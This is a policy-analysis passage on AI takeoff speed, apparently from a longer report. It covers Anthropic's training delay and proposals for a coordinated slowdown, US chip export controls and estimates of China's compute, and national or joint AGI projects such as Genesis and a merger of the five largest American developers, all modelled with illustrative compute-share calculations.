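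A pause in training can also delay AI development by less than its length suggests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both descriptions could be right, because Anthropic can lose six weeks of sales from a late product while losing less than six weeks of research progress.

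Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

### Slowing down together

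If each company would slow down provided the others did too, they face a coordination problem. In 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. None did, and Lawfare's explanation is that no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an arrangement that would let developers verify that their rivals had slowed down, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A month later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

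Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that an extra year or two, if developers used the time well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

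An agreement to slow down is legally awkward because it resembles a cartel. In the worked example of a race, five laboratories would raise their combined profit by more than 40% by agreeing to act like one owner, even if the slower pace made nobody safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust action may deter even beneficial cooperation. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

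David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suspects the companies' motives. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller developers can't. His suspicion is reasonable, because in the worked race each survivor's expected profit would rise from $11 billion to $18 billion if rules reduced the field from five laboratories to three. The objection is weaker against rules that cover only the most capable models, because these slow the companies that are asking for them.

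One proposal in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new leading model to improve later ones. At most four to six successive models a year could then each help build the next, however fast the research went. Lifland estimates that if this rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that two-week waits throughout takeoff would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, but if only Anthropic waits, a rival may reach them first.

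OpenAI also wants shared limits. It complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it has begun publishing a measure of its models' progress to encourage laboratories to measure progress in the same way. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous. Such information is more likely to help if the companies also have an agreement to enforce and can check each other's precautions. So far, these checks are incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

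By early December, Congress had passed no law to slow AI development. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, and on 3 December they met officials to set deadlines for implementing it. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the commitments announced at that meeting limits how fast a company may train its models or how much it may spend.

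## Export controls and the division of compute between the United States and China

Developers' shares of compute depend partly on government policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China has recently restricted its own companies' purchases of them. A model that tracks only total world compute can't show the effect of these policies, because the total is the same whether a chip goes to the United States or China.

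### Chips owned, hosted and used

By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with over 70% for the five largest American owners. The Chinese share has been falling. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Counting chips by location gives China about twice as large a share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

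The most relevant count for research is the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold.

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
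| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement gives the figure some support, but the 90% interval for the total is still 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute.

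Chips in Southeast Asia cause much of the disagreement between the counts. If Oracle owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance, they are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end would be nearly half of all the chips sold.

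Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate based on criminal cases and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains with one based on reports of how many dealers in China sell banned chips. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies officially own would raise their share of compute from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. The known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the total depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

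H100-equivalents may also understate what China's chips can do in a takeoff, because they leave out memory, and the speed of running a trained model often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that counts as only 0.15 of an H100, is arguably better than an H100 for serving models. AI systems that do research would also be trained models served on chips.

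### The controls since 2022

The October 2022 controls limited a chip's arithmetic performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100, so it designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic performance as its standard chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them. In October 2023 the United States restricted these too, and Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

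The Biden administration published a broader "AI diffusion rule" in January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips. The Trump administration announced that year that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the January 2026 rule. Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing and were subject to a 25% tariff.

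Washington approved nearly 880,000 chips in total, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Few reached the mainland. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that in July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal". China began to admit some chips in August, but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The allowance was up to 100,000 chips per company, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China.

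On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a company based in China remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export because no chip or software changed hands, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this second requirement but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

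In December 2026 the H200 policy is therefore still formally in place, but Nvidia ships no H200s to China. The remote-access rule was due to take effect on 19 November, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February, to get a licence. When China responded to the rule, it promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

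### What China can make itself

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, at about 880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million. Huawei's output for the year is about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

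The most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips use Chinese-made memory of this type. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and the rest use imports that Chinese companies smuggled or had stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

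If Huawei had more memory, the low transistor density of its chips would still limit its computing power. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's latest chips. Huawei can partly compensate by putting more silicon in each chip and connecting thousands of chips in one system, but larger chips fail more often in production, and larger systems spend more time moving data.

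Software is a third obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it returned to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch still thinks Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones.

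Forecasts for the end of the decade are less one-sided. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than ten times its current output but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analysts at Futurum, is more hopeful for China. It expects China's AI processors to be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028, and notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from them grew nearly 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But revenue is weak evidence of computing power, since Huawei's customers can't freely buy anything better.

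### The two blocs as two developers

Suppose each country ran all its AI compute as a single developer in a software-only takeoff and learned nothing from the other. The table gives the illustrative time ratio s^(−λ), relative to the aggregate developer, for the American share by location and for each of the three Chinese shares.

| Bloc and measure | Share | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
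| United States, chips in the country | 72% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| China, chips its companies own | 5% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 |
| China, chips in the country | 10% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| China, chips its companies can use | 14% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

At λ = 0.5, a takeoff that lasts one year for the aggregate developer would last about 14 months for the United States and 32 months for China, if China used all the compute it could. A model that treats the world as a single developer is therefore fairly close for a United States acting as one developer, but far too fast for an isolated China.

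The American bloc also starts with better software. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a seven-month lead makes American software about 2.9 times as efficient. With about five times as many chips as Chinese companies can use, the United States would have roughly 15 times as much effective compute as China.

These shares describe the chips that exist when a takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts only months, restrictions on new chips hardly change the shares, and nobody can recall the chips already in China. But a data centre can immediately cut off a customer who rents chips. Rented chips make up more than a third of China's compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and losing all of them would slow Chinese research by about 20% at λ = 0.5. If the same chips went to American developers, American research would speed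 up by only 3.5%, because those developers already have so many.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold in the November rule by renting from many unconnected data centres. Replacing a million H100-equivalents this way would take nearly 1,400 separate arrangements. ChinaTalk doubts that even the chips already being rented are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the ChinaTalk article replied that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are probably the bigger barrier. The reader's view seems more plausible for a takeoff, since AI researchers could work inside the foreign data centre and send home only their results.

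### Who gets the chips and how many there are

As long as chip factories are at full capacity, export controls mainly affect who gets the chips. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue because it has a backlog of other orders. She has an interest in reassuring investors, and the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If Kress is right, other customers will buy the chips and the total number sold worldwide will barely change.

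Moving chips from one country to the other can still change how fast each does research. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls. Suppose that without controls Chinese developers could now use 25% of the world's compute instead of 14%, and American developers could use 61% instead of 72%. At λ = 0.5, the controls would make American research 9% faster and Chinese research 25% slower.

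The total research done in the two blocs would fall by about 5%, because the chips moved to the developer that gets less from each additional one. But the most capable AI would improve faster, since the leader would have more compute. This could reverse if the leader learned enough from China. In this example, the controls would slow the American frontier if American developers' useful inflow from China was above about 0.54. (The calculation assumes that crowding happens separately within each bloc. If it happened across the whole field and everyone shared everything, moving chips would make no difference to speed.)

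Export controls reduce the compute available worldwide when they leave chips unused or stop factories from making them. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong equal 3% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. No one is using them for research while they are in storage, though China's import limits are at least as responsible for this as American policy. If they had all gone to Chinese developers, Chinese research would have been about 10% faster at λ = 0.5.

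Restrictions on chipmaking equipment reduce the world's total compute because the factories that China can't build aren't automatically built elsewhere. At present, they probably slow the world's research only slightly. If Huawei could double its 2026 output without taking memory from anyone else, the added compute would be less than 4% of what Nvidia ships. Even if research effort worldwide grew by the same proportion, research would speed up by less than 2% at λ = 0.5.

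Export controls could have a larger effect on total compute in future, in either direction. If other customers stopped absorbing Nvidia's supply, the loss of Chinese buyers would mean fewer chips. If the controls led China to build factories it would not otherwise have built, they could eventually increase the world's supply.

### Whether algorithms cross the border

China's position also depends on θ_F, its useful inflow from American research. The next table applies the two-developer model with an initial lag of seven months, λ = 0.5, r = 1, a fixed stock of chips and an American share of 72%. American developers gain a useful inflow of 0.1 from China in every row except the first.

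| Useful inflow to China (θ_F) | Lag after a year if China has 5% of world compute | Lag after a year if China has 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with no exchange either way | 15.8 months | 13.7 months |
| 0.2 | 13.6 months | 11.6 months |
| 0.4 | 11.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.6 | 8.9 months | 7.0 months |
| 0.8 | 6.6 months | 4.7 months |

Raising the inflow from 0 to 0.8 shortens the lag by about nine months, while nearly tripling China's compute shortens it by about two months. Reducing the inflow from 0.4 to 0.2 sets China back slightly more than removing almost two-thirds of its compute. So if the United States wants to stay ahead during a takeoff, keeping methods and model outputs secret could matter more than keeping more chips from reaching China.

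With 14% of the world's compute, China needs a useful inflow of about 0.6 to keep its lag constant. That would be hard to reach if leading developers closed off distillation and the other channels that now help followers. Inflow may have been that high in recent years, since China has stayed fairly close behind with far fewer chips, but much of China's research then depended on people.

The controls may also lower θ_F, since some methods are of little use without a lot of compute. Because the table treats compute and inflow separately, it probably understates the controls' effect.

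### Do the controls widen the gap or close it?

Supporters of the controls think they matter more as AI takes over research. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, and the United States and China had equally many of equal quality, they would advance at the same speed. Once AI did all the research, China's 14% of world compute would let it advance at only 44% of the American speed (at λ = 0.5 and with equally good software). The real change would be smaller, because human researchers already need chips for experiments.

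McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the export controls should therefore stay. Epoch's production estimates support the claim about Huawei. They also imply that China's share of world compute will keep falling unless China imports, smuggles or rents more, because Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is lower than China's existing share.

Opponents reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?* reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies can't sell there. Huang's company wanted to sell to China, but some evidence supports his warning. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's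 AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but describes how the controls could help it. A shortage of compute gives Chinese laboratories a reason to adapt their software closely to the chips they have. As they move work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults that the company can fix, and the better chips then attract more work. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, criticises the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* for almost completely ignoring Chinese chip production. It argues that within one to three years a Huawei system of 384 connected chips could in principle support AI that rivals systems built on Nvidia's hardware, if cost is no object and everything works. Those conditions are demanding, and even a well-designed system does not solve the shortage of chips needed to build it.

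It is less clear that selling China more American chips would slow Huawei down. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment already prevent Huawei from meeting demand, and that the Chinese government would keep demand for Huawei's chips high anyway. China's response to the H200 supports this argument, since it let in only a few of the chips when the United States allowed their sale. Earlier controls may have persuaded the Chinese government that it could not rely on American suppliers, but if so, relaxing them in 2026 did not change its mind.

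The controls might also backfire by pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient. To make up for its smaller compute share during a takeoff, China would need to get about 2.3 times as much progress as the United States from the same research input. This advantage would have to persist, so a single efficient model would not be enough, and it would have to stay in China. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and models, and an American developer that copies an efficient method can use it on more chips. Methods that spread this way speed up both countries without doing much to close the gap.

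I think much of the disagreement is about when takeoff happens. The controls reduce China's compute now, while any benefit to its chip industry would take years. A software-only takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would begin while Huawei was still producing around 1% to 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and the controls would have widened the American lead. If takeoff began well after 2030, China might have a much larger chip industry than it would have built without the controls. Whether that closed the gap would depend on how quickly Nvidia and its suppliers had grown.

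### Neither country is one developer

The two-bloc calculation repeats the single-developer assumption on a smaller scale. It treats the United States' entire 72% share of compute as belonging to one developer, but even OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, had less compute than Chinese companies could use in total.

China's compute is also divided among developers. If the largest could use a quarter of it, that developer would have about 710,000 H100-equivalents. At λ = 0.5 and with no exchange, it would advance at 64% of OpenAI's speed, while China as a whole would advance at 44% of the United States' speed. The gap between the leading companies could therefore be much smaller than the gap between the countries.

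Chinese laboratories release more of their models openly than American companies do, so results may also spread more easily among them, and dividing the research might slow them less. But they have less money to buy chips. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

American licensing can also affect which Chinese company leads. In *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Eastland and Ford describe licensing data showing that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips. Business Today reports that this was the full amount Tencent had requested, while Alibaba got permission to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

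## National and joint projects that pool compute and research

Either country would look more like the single developer in the models if a consolidated project pooled the compute and researchers of several of its companies under one direction. Forecasters, government advisers and safety researchers have proposed such projects for years. By late 2026 governments had started programmes described in some of the same language, but none of these programmes has merged two leading developers.

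### When a single-developer model would fit

A project has to meet four conditions before the equations for one developer describe it well.

- It pools its chips, so that any team can use any of them. Its compute share is then the sum of its members' shares.
- Its members share code and results immediately, so they all work with the same software efficiency.
- One leadership sets the research agenda, so teams repeat each other's work only when the leaders want them to.
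- It has no serious rival outside.

A project that pools its chips, shares its results and follows one agenda fits a model of the leading developer, even if it has rivals. If it has no serious rival, it also fits a model of the aggregate developer. A project that pools only some of its resources fits neither model. For example, if five laboratories put their chips in one building but hide their code from each other, none of them can do research at the speed that the building's total compute implies.

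How weak a rival must be before a modeller can leave it out depends on what is being forecast. In the two-developer model with λ = 0.5, equally good software and a useful inflow of 0.1, a rival with a tenth of the project's compute adds only about 3% to the project's speed. A modeller could leave that rival out of a forecast of speed but would need to include it in a forecast of who holds power, because it might steal the project's AI.

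### The proposals

The best-known account of a national project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work) by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to pay for enormous amounts of computing. The companies might remain legally separate and work as contractors, as Boeing does for the Defense Department. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join, partly because DeepMind is in London and East Asian firms supply the chips.

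This plan would pool chips, results and the research agenda. But Aschenbrenner expects the project to race against China, so it would be a leading developer with a rival.

He also calls the project inevitable, which is harder to defend. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily a single one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. Governments can also get what they want through contracts, without a merger. In the discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a commenter answers that AI is more like nuclear weapons than like aviation or electricity, because a government can monitor the hardest step. That is a good reason to expect heavy government involvement, but it doesn't show that there will be a single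 project, since a government can also monitor several companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such contracts would raise the companies' spending without requiring them to share chips or results, so the programme could leave the number of developers unchanged.

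Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Most would have governments pay jointly for a large computing centre and let researchers from member countries use it. A shared facility doesn't require a single research agenda. At CERN, two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the same accelerator and both searched for the Higgs boson, so that each could check the other's results. Private developers would also keep operating outside such a centre unless governments closed them or bought them out.

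Some safety-first plans do deal with outside rivals. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Of the proposals here, only this one would meet all four conditions, but only if the ban held, and that is the hardest part to achieve.

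Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview for Forethought, the researcher Rose Hadshar discusses modelling such a project on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964. Its member countries bought shares in one satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. Under this model, the United States could keep the most votes, which makes the plan more realistic. Forethought describes the papers in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and doesn't plan to continue most of the work.

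In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a smaller commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI had put all its compute behind Anthropic at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have had 18% of the world's AI compute instead of 7%. At λ = 0.5, its research would have been 57% faster (an illustrative calculation that ignores what Anthropic already learned from OpenAI). But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and the charter gives little guidance for when several companies are close to success at once, which is the most likely situation given how close the leaders have been to each other.

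### What governments have done

The American government's nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform. The platform is meant to apply AI to fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials, and its goals do not include building the world's most capable general model.

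A year into the Genesis Mission, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*). The companies' combined pledge is about a twentieth of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

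Genesis also divides its research among many projects, with 297 in the first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. So rival companies contribute to Genesis without sharing the methods behind their leading models with each other.

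Congress has been cautious about funding the Genesis mission. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis-related spending at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that funding limits its impact.

In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. In early December the force met the companies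 that had signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits. The accord could lead them to adopt similar precautions, but it doesn't pool chips or research.

The talks between the United States and China are even further from a joint project. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover notification, not technological cooperation. One of them, Paul Triolo, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

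In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went somewhat further, saying the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough,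 and that the meeting came only days after the new American chip restrictions.

In a takeoff model, sharing test methods might increase the useful safety research each country gets from the other, but it would do little for research that makes AI more capable.

| Project | Pooled chips | Shared results | One agenda | No serious rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's government project | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
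| The commission's programme | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |
| "CERN for AI" | For members' shared work | Mostly | Not necessarily | No |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ban holds |
| OpenAI's charter promise | Between two developers | Between two developers | Probably | No |
| Genesis Mission | A small part | In part | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |
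| US–China dialogue | No | Incident warnings, perhaps test methods | No | No |

### Merging the five largest American developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with 11% for OpenAI alone. A merger of the five would have had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The table gives illustrative figures for a software-only takeoff. As before, the time ratio is the length of the takeoff divided by the length of one by the aggregate developer.

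| λ | OpenAI alone | Five developers merged | Speed-up for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 times |
| 2/3 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 times |

These figures assume that OpenAI would otherwise learn nothing from the other four, so they are upper limits on what the merger adds. If crowding happens only inside organisations and λ is 0.5, the merger speeds up OpenAI's progress only when its useful inflow from the others is below about 0.28. Above that, OpenAI would progress faster if the four remained separate rivals.

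A merged laboratory could also stop serving customers and use every chip for research. At the end of 2025, it would then have had seven times OpenAI's research compute and, at λ = 0.5, would have worked 2.7 times as fast. The government would have to replace the lost income.

### How large an AI Manhattan Project could get

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if the government started a national AI project, consolidated private compute and spent the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Those shares, about 0.4% and 0.8%, would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume that the money and political support are available, and look for physical limits.

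The estimate comes from two calculations. In the first, spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware that improves by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers and gives about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 3 × 10^29 operations. The headline figure, 2 × 10^29, is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

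Power would not prevent this, in their view. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

Both calculations assign all the chips to one training run for 100 days. A project that kept most of its chips on experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, would train a much smaller model. Berg and Ho also calculate that if the project spent no more than the companies would have and kept the usual ratio between total compute and the largest run, consolidation would make the largest run four to five times bigger, equal to about one year of growth. They add that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that buying so many chips would drive up prices,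 and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one.

The industry has grown so fast since July 2025 that this project no longer looks extraordinary. OpenAI alone would have about 28 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if its compute kept quadrupling each year, though that pace would be hard to sustain. The five developers together would have about 55 million even if their compute only tripled each year. The largest cloud companies and Meta already plan capital spending for 2026 of three times the Apollo-sized budget. A government today would therefore add more by deciding who uses the chips that companies are already buying than by spending money.

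### Duplication inside the Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project deliberately duplicated a great deal of work. In 1942 its scientific advisers had five ways to make material for a bomb and couldn't tell which would succeed. Three separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, magnets or diffusion of a gas through fine barriers. The other two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The government pursued all five at first, then dropped the centrifuges. In 1944 it added another enrichment method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately.

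The Manhattan Project had spent $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, about $1 billion of it on three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. None of the plants worked well enough alone, so engineers eventually passed uranium from one to the next. The project also built two different designs of bomb. A single leadership controlled nearly all of this work and still paid for several routes to the same result, because it was more worried about delay than about waste.

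A consolidated AI project would face the same choice. If the five merged developers backed three very different approaches and divided their compute equally among them, each team would work only 8% faster than OpenAI does alone at λ = 0.5. This illustrative calculation assumes that crowding happens within each team. The project would be less exposed to choosing the wrong approach, but it would make hardly any faster progress on the one that eventually worked. A model that gives one developer all the compute and applies it to one body of software would leave out this trade-off.

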